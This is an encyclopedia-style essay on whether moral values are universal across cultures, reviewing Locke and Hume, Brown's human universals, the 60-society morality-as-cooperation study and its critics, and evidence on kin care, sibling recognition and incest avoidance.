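# Moral universals across cultures and the limits of human value variation

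## What does it mean to call a value universal?

A moral universal is a value or rule that appears in every known society. A value here is anything that a person or society treats as worth promoting, protecting or honouring, such as a child's health, a promise or a grandfather's grave. Anthropologists look for moral universals in ethnographies, which are fieldworkers' accounts of the societies they have lived in, while psychologists use surveys and experiments. Philosophers argued about moral universals long before either profession existed, often because they wanted to know whether morality comes from nature or custom.

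Moral universals also matter to a more recent argument about the long-run future. According to this argument, our descendants' values could drift only so far because all humans share much the same evolved brain, while the values of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have no such limits. To judge this argument, we need to know how much human values vary, which depends a good deal on what counts as two societies having the same value.

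### Four levels of agreement

Two societies agree at the level of the *concern* if, for example, both regard theft as bad. This is agreement about moral valence, which is only whether a society regards a behaviour as morally good or bad. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, predicted that every culture considers it morally good to leave a thing with whoever already has it. They checked this and six similar predictions against the ethnographic records of 60 societies.

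The same two societies may still give property a different *priority*. Both condemn theft, but one excuses a starving man who steals a loaf and the other flogs him. Curry and colleagues allow for conflicts between values. They expect people to condemn a cooperative act only when it undermines some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves keep faith with one another in order to rob a bank. Much of the variation that psychologists have measured seems to be in priority. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) reviews comparisons of Western and Asian participants and describes a common set of moral concerns to which cultures give different weights.

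Moral rules also differ in *scope*, the set of beings to whom people apply them. In *No Innate Practical Principles*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke describes a highwayman who deals fairly with his fellow highwaymen and then robs or kills the next honest man he meets. If we ask only whether the highwayman has a rule about property, we will answer yes and miss that the rule protects only other highwaymen.

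Finally, people who share a value, rank it alike and extend it to the same beings can still differ over its *application*, meaning whether a particular act violates it. Suppose two villages hold the same view of stealing, but only one believes that dead ancestors still own a certain grove. Only that village would consider a man who cuts timber there a thief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes this as a prominent reply to claims of deep moral disagreement, since people may be applying the same value in different circumstances or with different factual beliefs, including religious ones. David Wong's *Descriptive relativism* (1998) reports that relativists accept this reply for some disputes but deny that it can cover others, such as whether it is right to eat animals or to sacrifice one innocent person to save a hundred.

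The levels overlap. A dispute over abortion can be described as one about scope (whom does the rule against killing protect?) or about application (is a foetus a person?), and the choice of description affects how much agreement one finds.

How broadly one describes the concern matters even more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses courage as an example. If courage means confronting a difficulty for the sake of some perceived good, almost everyone values it, including warriors and pacifists. If it means a soldier's readiness to face death in battle, pacifists may well not value it. The broad description makes courage nearly universal, but knowing that a people values courage in that sense gives almost no clue to what they will do. Similarly, "respect possession" could hold everywhere without settling who ends up with the land.

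### Kinds of universal

The anthropologist Donald Brown revived the study of universals with his 1991 book *Human Universals*. In *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, Brown (2004) calls a trait an absolute universal if it occurs among all peoples known to ethnography and history, and a near-universal if there are a few known or suspected exceptions. Making fire is a near-universal because reliable accounts describe a handful of peoples who kept and used fire without knowing how to start one.

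A statistical universal is a trait that appears in unrelated societies more often than chance would explain, though many societies may lack it. Brown's example is the word for the pupil of the eye. A surprising number of unrelated languages use a word meaning "little person", presumably because people everywhere see a small reflection of themselves in other people's eyes.

A conditional universal has an if-then form. For example, if a culture prefers one hand for greetings and oaths, it prefers the right. Brown compares such universals to calluses, which not everyone has but anyone will develop with enough friction, and he locates the real universal in the underlying rule or mechanism. A moral version might be that if a society stores wealth a thief could carry off, it punishes theft. Such a rule could hold without exception, yet visible morality could still change completely once the condition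 no longer held.

Biologists' general term for this is plasticity, which here means the capacity of one architecture to produce different values in different environments. Singh (2025), in *Cultural Universals*, gives jealousy as an example. Its severity varies considerably between societies, and part of the variation seems to correlate with how much parents invest in their children and how certain fathers can be of their paternity.

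A society can also lack a behaviour even though its people have the psychology behind it, so the absence of a custom is weak evidence that people lack the capacity for it. Lullabies exist across a wide range of societies, but the Northern Aché of Paraguay seem to have lost them after a series of population collapses. Singh therefore classes lullabies as a behavioural near-universal, but judges that the psychological mechanisms for making and responding to them are probably universal.

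A value can be universal across societies without being shared by every individual. Brown points out that music exists in all societies, though many people never make any. Similarly, every society may condemn theft and still have members who steal. People can also live by rules they are unable to state, just as they can speak grammatically without having a concept of grammar.

All of this concerns what people value, not what is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two theses that are often called relativism. Descriptive moral relativism is the empirical claim that moral disagreements between societies are deep and widespread, and much more significant than the agreements. Metaethical moral relativism is the claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. Philosophers generally agree that the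 first would not directly establish the second. Agreement does not establish moral truth either. Brown counts ethnocentrism and revenge among the human universals, but being universal does not make them good. Similarly, when the argument about the future concludes that some beings will have values "closer to ours", it does not follow that those values will be better.

### From Locke to Brown's list

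Locke was attacking the idea that moral rules are innate, stamped on every mind by God. If a rule were innate, he argued, everybody would know it to be a law and know that breaking it would certainly be punished, so no whole society would openly and calmly break it. He wrote that no rule has a better claim to be innate than that parents should preserve their children, yet the Greeks and Romans left unwanted infants out to die without pity or remorse. He exempted only those rules that are "absolutely necessary to hold society together", and added that societies commonly neglect even these in dealing with each other, so the scope of these rules is often limited to a society's own members.

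Locke accepted that nature gives everyone a desire for happiness and an aversion to misery, and denied only that it gives anyone moral knowledge. His objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to modern claims about evolved drives and learning biases. His explanation of the moral agreement that does exist is a greater challenge to them. He thought people everywhere praise virtue because it is profitable, and each person gains when others practise it. If he was right, people could come to share moral rules by recognising their own interests, without any special moral faculty.

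Sixty years later, David Hume drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. In *A Dialogue* (1751), a traveller describes a country whose most admired citizen has married his sister, killed his own child, helped to stab a friend and benefactor to death and finally hanged himself. The country turns out to be ancient Athens, though the stabbing is modelled on the murder of Caesar. Hume's narrator compares moral differences to the courses of the Rhine and the Rhone, which rise in the same mountain and are pulled by the same gravity, but flow north and south because the ground slopes differently. He adds that the Athenian father, if asked why he killed his child, would reply that he loved it and thought the poverty it would inherit a worse evil than death.

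Locke thus took infanticide as proof that concern for children is not universal, while Hume took it as an example of that same concern applied differently. Neither had much evidence. Hume took the father's answer from Plutarch, and it doesn't show how many Athenian fathers felt that way. His other cases come mostly from the Greeks, Romans, French and English, who had been reading and copying one another for two thousand years. Societies that share ancestors or neighbours are not independent pieces of evidence, a difficulty known as Galton's problem.

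Hume also accepted that peoples could differ in their priorities, since a people at war will honour the military virtues above the peaceable ones. In the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he wrote that "Mankind are so much the same, in all times and places" that we learn nothing new on the point from history, but a few pages later he acknowledged the great force of custom and education in moulding the mind from infancy.

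By the middle of the twentieth century, anthropologists in the United States had shifted their emphasis to custom. The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) recounts that Melville Herskovits wrote a response for his profession while the United Nations was drafting its declaration of human rights. People usually remember the resulting *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) for the sentence "Standards and values are relative to the culture from which they derive". But it also affirms that all societies have ideas of right and wrong, and criticizes Europeans and Americans for consistently overlooking a "hard core of similarities between cultures". Curry and colleagues even cite Herskovits for the claim that private property, in some form, appears to be universal.

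Brown came to the subject by losing a bet that he could find a society that reversed every item on a list of sex differences. His colleague Donald Symons, with whom he was teaching a seminar, had proposed the list as common to all cultures. Brown later compiled his own list of universals, which includes reciprocity, empathy and the concept of property. Steven Pinker reprinted it as an appendix to *The Blank Slate* (2002). According to that appendix, *Donald E. Brown's List of Human Universals*, the list consists mainly of "surface" traits that ethnographers had noted, and it leaves out near-universals and conditional universals.

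Critics still object that the list came without data to support it. Curry and colleagues note that, for lack of definitive evidence, Brown could assert that some morals are universal and the philosopher Jesse Prinz could assert that none are. Brown largely conceded the point, writing that in most cases the sampling behind such claims "has not been rigorous". But he argued that even two societies can be highly suggestive if they are different enough, and offered as an example film from the 1930s of Australian prospectors meeting New Guinea highlanders who had never seen outsiders. Similarities between two such societies can suggest a universal, but they cannot rule out an exception in a third.

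### The argument under test

The argument about the future has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Human societies vary in their values only within limits.
2. Evolved architecture, meaning the brain systems, drives and learning biases that humans share through common descent, sets those limits.
3. Our descendants will keep that architecture.
4. AI systems lack it.
5. Therefore our descendants' values will stay closer to ours than the values of AI systems will.

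"Descendants" means all future beings who come from humans by reproduction, including any with altered biology. The comparison is between descendants and AI successors, which are AI systems that come to shape the long-run future in place of humans.

Premise 1 is close to what Brown calls a universal pool, a finite stock of options from which each society draws, as each language draws on a limited range of speech sounds, so it does not require any one value to be universal. The evidence for it comes from ethnography, history and surveys, and is considered separately at each of the four levels because societies could agree closely about concerns but hardly at all about scope. Researchers now have standard samples for this purpose, one of 186 societies and another of 60, though Singh warns that these leave out much of human diversity and that the societies in them are not fully independent.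 Wider sampling has cast doubt on confident claims before. Psychologists long held that personality varies along five main dimensions, but then found only two among the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia.

Premise 2 concerns causes. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong uses a small calculation to argue that the architecture itself must be nearly the same in everyone. If a complex adaptation needs six genes working together, and each is carried independently by a tenth of the population, the chance that one individual has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Selection would therefore rarely have a complete adaptation to favour, so a complex adaptation can evolve only when nearly all the genes it needs are already common in the species.

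That is a good reason to expect the same basic emotions everywhere, although individuals may still differ in single genes and in how strongly a shared system operates. It does not show that this machinery keeps values within limits. Useful customs may have spread from one society to another, or societies may have separately found the same solutions to the same problems, much as Locke supposed. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence in which one cause varies and the others stay constant. Such evidence can come from infants who have learned little, people with unusual brains or genes, and other species with similar social problems.

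Premise 3 is partly about genetics, including how fast human biology changes and how far people will choose to change it. But a descendant could keep every gene and still live outside the conditions under which the limits held. Brown likens some modern behaviour to that of animals in zoos, and suggests that nationalism may be an overgrowth of an ethnocentrism that for millennia worked on a much smaller scale. Hume met the same difficulty. His traveller asks about Diogenes and Pascal, who lived by opposite and equally strange rules and were both generally admired in their own ages. Hume's narrator has no principle that covers them, and replies that an experiment which succeeds in air will not always succeed in a vacuum, and that once people take up such "artificial lives" no one can answer for what will please them. Evidence from past societies likewise comes from ordinary conditions, and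 may not apply to descendants who live outside them.

Premise 4 depends on whether an AI system, which has no genes and no childhood, also lacks whatever the architecture contributes to human values. Training might supply that contribution, since developers use enormous quantities of human writing and then human judgments of the system's answers. The relevant evidence is how such systems behave, especially in situations unlike their training.

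Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion also requires that nothing else keeps AI values as close to ours as evolved architecture keeps our descendants' values. For instance, if human values were limited mainly by the problems of living together, any AI system that faced the same problems might have some of the same limits. The argument also needs a way to measure "closer". Descendants who condemned theft as firmly as anyone alive today, but applied the rule only to their own kind, would be close to present values at one level and far from them at another.

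## Which kinds of cooperation are praised in every society studied?

The most direct evidence that societies share moral concerns comes from research on cooperation. Curry and colleagues tested seven predictions in 60 societies. The predictions came from the theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that moral rules are solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. Unlike Brown, Curry and colleagues used a theory to choose the behaviours in advance.

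### Seven problems and the rules that solve them

The theory starts from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends on what others do. In a non-zero-sum game, both sides can gain if they find a way to cooperate, unlike in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Curry and colleagues argue that morality consists of the instincts natural selection gave our ancestors for solving non-zero-sum games, together with the customs and institutions people added later. If so, there should be several kinds of moral rule, because there are several kinds of these games.

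Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes its carrier help relatives can spread if they gain enough compared with what the carrier loses. The theory therefore predicts that people everywhere will praise those who look after their children and help their families. Groups also need to coordinate. Hunters who would all do better by chasing the same animal must still agree on one, and leaders, conventions and badges of membership help them do so. The corresponding rule is to be loyal to the group, which includes following its customs.

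Exchange brings a temptation to cheat. If one farmer helps another with the harvest in return for help next week, the second farmer does best by accepting the help and staying at home. One solution is reciprocity, which means cooperating only with people who cooperate in return. For Curry and colleagues, reciprocity includes gratitude, paying debts and making amends, but also revenge.

The other four rules deal with disputes over something both sides want. Suppose two men want the same fishing spot, which is worth 4 to either of them, and losing a fight is worth −10. If they are evenly matched, a fight is worth (4 − 10)/2 = −3 to each man on average, so both would do better to avoid one. They could share the spot and get 2 each. They could leave it to whoever was there first, which is also worth 2 on average if each man is first half the time. Or, if one man is clearly stronger, he could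 show his strength and the other could withdraw with nothing, which is better for him than losing a fight. The theory predicts that people will praise the behaviour behind each of these solutions: fairness in dividing things, respect for prior possession, bravery in those who display their strength, and deference in those who give way.

When two men want the same spot, any rule they both recognise, such as leaving it to the elder, would settle the dispute about equally well. So game theory can explain why people need some rule for such disputes, but not why they would settle on a particular one.

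The prediction is only that people will regard these behaviours as morally good wherever the behaviours arise, so a society with nothing to divide might have no view about fair division. A society that thought it wrong in itself to help one's family would be a counterexample.

### The record of 60 societies

To look for counterexamples, Curry and colleagues searched the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies that anthropologists have indexed paragraph by paragraph. They used a sample of 60 societies that the archive's compilers had drawn at random within world regions, partly to reduce Galton's problem. For each of these societies, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages, including work by a trained ethnographer who stayed for more than a year and had a working knowledge of the language.

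Curry and colleagues collected the paragraphs indexed under "Ethics" or "Norms" and searched the rest of the archive for keywords, which they list in a supplement to the study. The keywords include "loyalty", "duty" and "praise", which would tend to match passages expressing approval, but also "nepotism", "vice" and "immoral", which could have matched criticism of the seven behaviours. They gathered 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704.

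Two authors independently read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented each behaviour as morally good or morally bad. After settling their differences, they had 1,426 relevant paragraphs. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then recoded them. The two sets of codes matched in 87% of decisions, but coders will often agree by chance when most paragraphs don't mention most of the behaviours. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is moderate by the usual standards. The three coders then discussed their disagreements until they had resolved them all.

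They ended up with 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour was morally good.

| Behaviour | Societies where observed (of 60) | Positive observations | Kappa before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 218 | 0.75 |
| Helping kin | 47 | 214 | 0.52 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 | 0.47 |
| Reciprocating | 43 | 151 | 0.66 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 | 133 | 0.56 |
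| Being brave | 32 | 101 | 0.65 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 17 | 0.14 |

The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to one ethnographer, they believe that "to steal openly from others is admirable" because it shows dominance and a lack of fear. Seven other paragraphs describe the Chuuk approving of respect for property. Curry and colleagues therefore interpret the exception as a case where displaying strength, another cooperative value, outranked respecting property.

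"Is It Good to Cooperate?" concludes that Hume was right about moral universals and Locke was wrong. Its results do count against Locke's claim that, for almost any virtue, some society condemns it. However, the coders did not find any single one of the seven values in all 60 societies. They found evidence for 264 of the 420 possible pairings of a society with a value. The Taiwanese Hokkien record contained all seven values, while the Somali and Khasi records contained one each. The study therefore found that no society condemned any of the seven, which is weaker than finding that every society praised them all.

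Many of the 156 gaps probably reflect what ethnographers chose to write about. Few would bother to note that people approve of mothers who feed their children. Curry and colleagues found that the more paragraphs the archive held on a society, the more of the seven values they observed there, with a correlation of 0.43. They infer that coverage explains much of the variation. But this correlation accounts for only about 18% of it (0.43² ≈ 0.18), and the rest could reflect accidents of reporting and real differences between societies.

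Older surveys, done by other researchers for other purposes, give some independent support. Curry and colleagues report that these surveys found private property in 70 of 84 societies and at least moderate loyalty to the local community in 77 of 83. In a survey of ten foraging societies, all ten favoured helping kin and condemned stealing, but only five treated cheating as deviant. Support for revenge was more mixed, with 48 of 80 societies prescribing it.

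The evidence on fairness is by far the weakest. The study defined fairness as dividing something to settle or prevent a dispute. The third coder also counted general praise for sharing in many passages where the study did not, which is why kappa was only 0.14. Praise for sharing was common, but it was often unclear whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or anyone at all. Seventeen passages from nine societies do not show that fair division is a universal value, but because the definition was so narrow, they don't show that it is rare either.

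### How much the coding rules decide

The coding instructions raise a more serious worry. Coders could count a passage as positive if it said that people thought a behaviour good or obligatory, but the "mere mention" of family loyalty or property rights was also enough. In English, "loyalty" already implies approval, and "theft" and "cowardice" imply blame. A coder who followed this rule could record an ethnographer's choice of words as the moral view of the people described, and the theory would then look right partly because of the connotations of English words.

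The published results do not separate passages that qualified in this way from those that reported people's judgments. The third coder could not fully correct for this, because he or she followed the same instructions and saw only paragraphs that Curry and colleagues had already selected. However, the coders sometimes disagreed about whether a passage was positive or neutral, but never about whether it was positive or negative. Curry and colleagues also report finding no people who were explicitly indifferent to any of the seven behaviours. If a society despised those who helped their relatives, an ethnographer would probably have remarked on it, and the coders would have had no reason to score the passage as praise.

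The breadth of the categories also makes agreement easier. Reciprocity includes both seeking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises, so a society that demands revenge and one that urges the injured to accept an apology would both score as valuing it. Both societies do care about responding to what others have done, but as with courage, such a broad description gives little idea of how people will act.

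### Counting words in 256 societies

Hand-coding is slow, so for *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) built a dictionary that lets a computer look for the same seven values. They and five colleagues listed words and phrases for each value and its opposite, expanded the lists with a database of related words, and removed irrelevant additions by hand. The fairness list includes "split the difference" and "mediator", the deference list includes "fealty" and "second fiddle", and the list for failures of reciprocity includes "free riders". A program then calculates the percentage of a paragraph's words that come from each list.

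Alfano and colleagues applied their model to 9,653 paragraphs indexed under "Ethics", which covered the original 60 societies and 196 more. The model detected group loyalty in 88% of the additional societies, deference in 81%, family values and heroism in 78% each, property in 76%, reciprocity in 69% and fairness in 43%. Heroism here includes generosity as well as bravery. The percentages of moral words differed only slightly between world regions and between peoples who live by farming, herding, foraging or trade.

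When Alfano and colleagues compared the dictionary with the earlier hand-coding, the two agreed about 80% of the time. That figure overstates how well the dictionary detects moral values, because most paragraphs contain no evidence of any given value. Only 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs compared concerned family values, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been right 94% of the time. The dictionary found 110 of the 138, but it also flagged 469 paragraphs that the human coders had not, so about four in five of its detections were false alarms. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

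The errors carry over to whole societies. In the original 60 societies, the model detected fairness in 58%, whereas human coders had found it in 15%. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that their model overestimates prevalence. They argue that because word frequencies were similar in the old and new societies, the model probably makes similar errors in both, and the true prevalence is probably similar too. That inference is reasonable, but it relies on word counts rather than a second set of observations.

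The method also cannot detect whether a text praises or condemns a behavior, so a paragraph saying that it is good to help one's family would score the same as one saying that it is bad. Alfano and colleagues mention a passage in Matthew's gospel that is full of family words, but in which Jesus says he has come to set a man against his father. The larger study therefore shows that ethnographers use the vocabulary of these seven values when they write about ethics all over the world, but it does not repeat the test that produced 961 positive observations out of 962.

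Its most useful contribution may be the apparent counterexamples its authors found by reading some of the paragraphs themselves. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and regard healers as their heroes. This is close to the indifference to bravery that Curry and colleagues had not found in their 60 societies, although the !Kung don't condemn bravery and may well admire other kinds of courage.

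The Navajo example shows how much can depend on the observer. One ethnographer reports that the Navajo think every debt must be repaid and would be reluctant to accept a favour without giving something in return. Another reports that they have no idea of a moral obligation to reciprocate, and that one man thanked him by saying "you can do it again some day". If the archive had held only one of these accounts, the Navajo would have looked like either a clear example of the rule or a clear exception to it.

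Alfano and colleagues found several more peoples who admired some thefts. A Bedouin could be proud of stealing his enemy's cattle. Among the Sarakatsani, herders in Greece, even the victims of an animal thief admired him if he got away with it. The Pashtun of northern Pakistan encouraged children to steal from other houses and from each other, and saw success as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between values, not as a rejection of property. The Bedouin case looks more like a limit on the scope of the rule against robbery, which seems not to have protected enemies. The Sarakatsani and the Pashtun seem to have valued daring above property on these occasions.

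If people praise some thefts because they value bravery above property, the theory survives but becomes harder to refute. Curry and colleagues could explain almost any praised theft this way unless they can say beforehand which of the two conflicting values should come first. To test the theory more strictly, researchers would have to predict from a society's circumstances when its members will put bravery above property.

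More capable software might make such tests easier. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, gave seven language models 567 ethnographic descriptions of rituals and asked them to identify features such as dancing, initiation or psychological discomfort. Two of the team, Mullins and Whitehouse, had also worked on the 60-society study. The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1, penalizing them both for missing features and for reporting absent ones. On the main set of 115 features, the best average was 0.41. The models did best on features that ethnographers describe outright, such as singing, and worst on those that a reader has to infer, as is often the case with moral approval. But these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

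### Asking people directly

Every result so far depends on what outsiders wrote, mostly in English. Fieldworkers can avoid this by asking people to list what makes someone good or bad, a method called free-listing. Anthropologists have done this at eight sites, looking for ideas that recur across sites and ideas found at only one. Because people supply their own categories, free-listing can reveal virtues that a seven-category codebook would miss. However, eight sites are far fewer than 60 societies, and people may leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention.

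Questionnaires start from the researchers' categories but can show how strongly each person holds a value. In *Mapping morality with a compass*, Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa (2019) used one to test whether the seven values are distinct, so that someone could care a lot about property and very little about deference. They expected the values to be distinct because the different kinds of cooperation vary independently in social life. Over four studies, they found that seven dimensions described people's answers well. Answers to the rival Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which is based on five moral domains including care and purity, did not fit its five-part model.

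One half of the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire asks how relevant various considerations are to deciding what is right, and the other asks whether people agree with particular moral statements. *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* notes that only the relevance half fitted the data well in the original research. In *Cross-Cultural Validation of the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire in Brazil*, the relevance half fitted the answers of 223 Brazilians and worked the same way as in the original American sample, while the results for the other half were weaker. People thus seem to separate the seven values more clearly when they say what matters to morality than when they make moral judgments.

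### Is there more to morality than cooperation?

In comments published alongside the 60-society study, critics largely accepted the ethnographic findings but disputed the theory. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued that to show that morality *is* cooperation, one must show that people moralise cooperation and nothing else, and he thought they plainly moralise other things.

For example, he doubted that any culture is indifferent to what happens to the body of a loved one, and said that no culture is morally indifferent to masturbation, bestiality or infidelity. He found it hard to believe that people who condemn a man for bestiality are really complaining that he cooperates badly. He also said that anyone who walks up to a stranger and punches him in the face will have a lot to answer for in any community.

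Curry and colleagues replied that people judge harm by its effect on cooperation. They condemn an unprovoked attack, approve of punishment and self-defence, and tend to excuse harm done in open competition, as in the saying that all is fair in love and war. This is a good reply because it predicts when people will condemn a blow. On corpses, Curry and colleagues suggested that people moralise disgust only when it helps to solve a cooperative problem, such as protecting others from infection. That could explain rules about disposing of bodies safely, but it seems less able to explain why mourners want the dead treated with respect even when a body poses no risk.

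Curry and colleagues also proposed that sexual morality is "cooperation about sex". On this view, people praise marriage because couples team up to raise children, and condemn infidelity as cheating because partners promise each other exclusivity. These explanations are plausible, but the one for bestiality and masturbation is more strained. Curry and colleagues thought people might despise these acts in men as signs of an inability to attract a mate. If a theory can explain even this as a failure of cooperation, it is hard to think of a moral rule it could not explain. They accept that sexual morality is still poorly understood and that it remains to be seen whether their theory covers all of morality. Two years later, Bentahila and colleagues still thought the theory neglected the role of disgust.

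The supplement by Curry and colleagues summarises an analysis of survey answers from about 90 countries. A person's country accounted for 9% of the variation in views on cooperative matters such as lying, but 22% of the variation in views on reproductive matters such as homosexuality. A study limited to the seven cooperative behaviours may therefore leave out some of the subjects on which societies differ most.

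Bloom also asked what would count against the theory. He has utilitarian friends who deny that family ties have any special moral weight, and some anarchist communities reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues answered that these people are outliers, since a search of 60 societies had found no such views. They added that the views might be attempts at new moralities that will fail because they do not solve any cooperative problem. This is a fair defence of a claim about whole societies. But Bloom's friends presumably have the same evolved psychology as everyone else, and they still reject a rule that no recorded society rejects.

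The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban argued that moral rules often leave everyone worse off. In their account, the Indian taboo on killing cows let herds overgraze the land until people and cattle starved. Bans on selling kidneys prevent exchanges that would benefit both sides. People also commonly judge it wrong to kill one person to save five, although saving five seems more cooperative.

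Curry and colleagues accepted that morals can be destructive. They replied that people follow evolved and inherited rules of thumb rather than calculating the best result each time, so some rules will misfire, especially in new situations such as organ transplants. They also suggested that the cow might be a symbol of group identity or, as a Hindu saying has it, a mother. Harmful rules therefore don't refute the theory, but the existence of a moral rule in a society doesn't show that the rule solves a problem there.

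Smith and Kurzban also described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn a sum of money. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money according to work done, while the other thought it fairer to divide it equally. Both cared about fairness, or at least claimed to, but each favored the division that paid them more, so people can share a value and still disagree about how to apply it.

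### Strength, ranking and scope

Few of these objections threaten the finding that societies tend to praise the seven behaviours and very rarely condemn them. But Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a value was present, not how strongly it was held, so a society with one approving passage about bravery counted the same as a society with twenty. Word counts come a little closer to measuring strength. Alfano and colleagues found that words for bravery and generosity made up 0.78% of the text about herding peoples and 0.38% of the text about intensive farmers. However, an ethnographer may also write at length about a value because it is unusual or because people are arguing about it.

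The coding did not capture how societies ranked the values either. From their reading, Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse, and that some peoples felt an overwhelming duty to take revenge while others put the peace of the group first. They noted 18 passages, besides the Chuuk one, in which the seven values conflicted, and half of these set family against group. Their theory predicts that a society's priorities will depend on which kinds of cooperation are most valuable in its circumstances, but they lacked the data to test this.

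The codebook defines respect for property as not stealing or robbing, "from your group at least". Locke's highwayman, who robs strangers but deals fairly with other highwaymen, would meet that definition. Curry and colleagues also noticed considerable variation in who could own what. In some societies people could own other people, so a society that punished anyone who helped a slave to escape could have counted as respecting property.

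## Is care for children and kin found everywhere?

Helping kin has the most direct biological explanation of the seven values Curry and colleagues looked for. If our evolved psychology fixes any human value, it should fix this one. Yet parents in many societies have killed newborns, sent small children away or watched them die with little visible grief, and some thinkers have taught that nobody should favour their own family. These cases test how much people still care for kin when circumstances or ideas work against it.

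### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out how much relatives must gain before a gene for helping them can spread. Selection favours the help if

r × b > c

where r is the relatedness of the two individuals, b is the benefit to the one who receives help, and c is the cost to the helper. Biologists measure b and c in surviving offspring. *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* gives the rule in the equivalent form r > c/b.

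Relatedness is the chance that a gene in one individual has a copy in another because both inherited it from a shared ancestor. For full siblings this is 1/2, so selection favours helping a sibling only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. First cousins share two grandparents, and the chance of matching copies through each is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. Their relatedness is therefore 1/8, and the benefit must be more than eight times the cost. If helping costs someone one child, a sibling must gain at least three children, or a cousin at least nine.

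The rule can hold without anyone doing this arithmetic, and it does not predict that relatives will always get help. A parent and child are as closely related as full siblings, but parents give far more than they receive because a small child gains so much from food an adult can spare. If the child would gain little, or the parent would lose a lot, the rule can favour withholding care.

### How people recognise their relatives

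People cannot see one another's genes, so they need other ways to recognize relatives. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that the mind uses two cues to identify siblings. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, which among our ancestors almost always meant that the baby was a brother or sister. A younger child never saw its older siblings as newborns, so it relies on how long it lives with them while their parents are raising them.

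Lieberman and colleagues surveyed more than 600 people about their family history, how much they helped a particular sibling, how disgusting they would find sex with that sibling, and how wrong they thought incest between other people's siblings was. Among people who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby, those who had lived with the sibling longer helped the sibling more and were more averse to incest, but years of living together made no difference among people who had seen this care.

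Older siblings could have used either cue. Seeing their mother with the baby correlated at 0.32 with how much they later helped that sibling, and this fell only to 0.22 when the researchers controlled for years of living together. Years of living together correlated at 0.24 with helping, but this fell to 0.04 when they controlled for seeing the mother with the baby. These correlations are modest (0.32² ≈ 0.10, so the better cue accounted for about a tenth of the variation in helping), but the pattern matches the two-cue theory's prediction.

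Lieberman and colleagues found that years of living together predicted most of their measures better than people's beliefs about whether a sibling was genetically related. The effect appeared even when people knew that the sibling was adopted or a stepsibling, which suggests that children don't only learn from adults who their siblings are. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* also found that living together influenced sibling relationships more than genetic relatedness did.

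In 1891, the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that growing up together dulls sexual attraction. Two unusual ways of raising children have since provided the best-known evidence. In Israel's kibbutzim, or collective farming communities, unrelated children of similar ages grew up together in children's houses. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined nearly 3,000 marriages of people raised in kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same childhood group. None of those couples had spent all of their first six years together.

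In Taiwan, some families adopted a baby girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these "minor marriages" produced roughly 30% fewer children than marriages between people who met as adults, and were more likely to end in divorce. The families wanted these couples to marry and have children, so an incest taboo can hardly explain the results. But adopted daughters-in-law often came from poor families and may have been treated badly, which could also have harmed their marriages.

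The kibbutz evidence is weaker than the marriage count suggests. Young people left for military service and met many other possible partners. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed people raised in kibbutzim, many remembered being attracted to members of their group. Researchers also dispute when the effect develops. Lieberman and colleagues found that the total time spent together mattered more than the age at which it began. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found evidence for an early sensitive period, but only in men who had not seen their mother care for their baby sister and were within about three years of her age.

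If the theory is right, these cues also influence moral judgment. Curry and colleagues count avoiding inbreeding as part of family values. Lieberman and colleagues found that people without the cue of their mother's care condemned other people's incest more strongly if they had lived longer with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not if the sibling was of the same sex. This would be an example of an evolved mechanism shaping a moral view, but the two comparisons included only 47 and 30 people. A later study, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, found roughly the reverse, with an effect only for years spent with a same-sex sibling. It also had few participants, so the link to moral judgment remains uncertain.

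### When parents kill newborns

Locke cited the exposure of infants as evidence against innate moral rules, and the practice also occurred outside Greece and Rome. In *Anthropological Perspectives on Infanticide*, Brewis judges from the ethnographic evidence that infanticide is at least close to a cultural universal, although some societies practise it much more than others.

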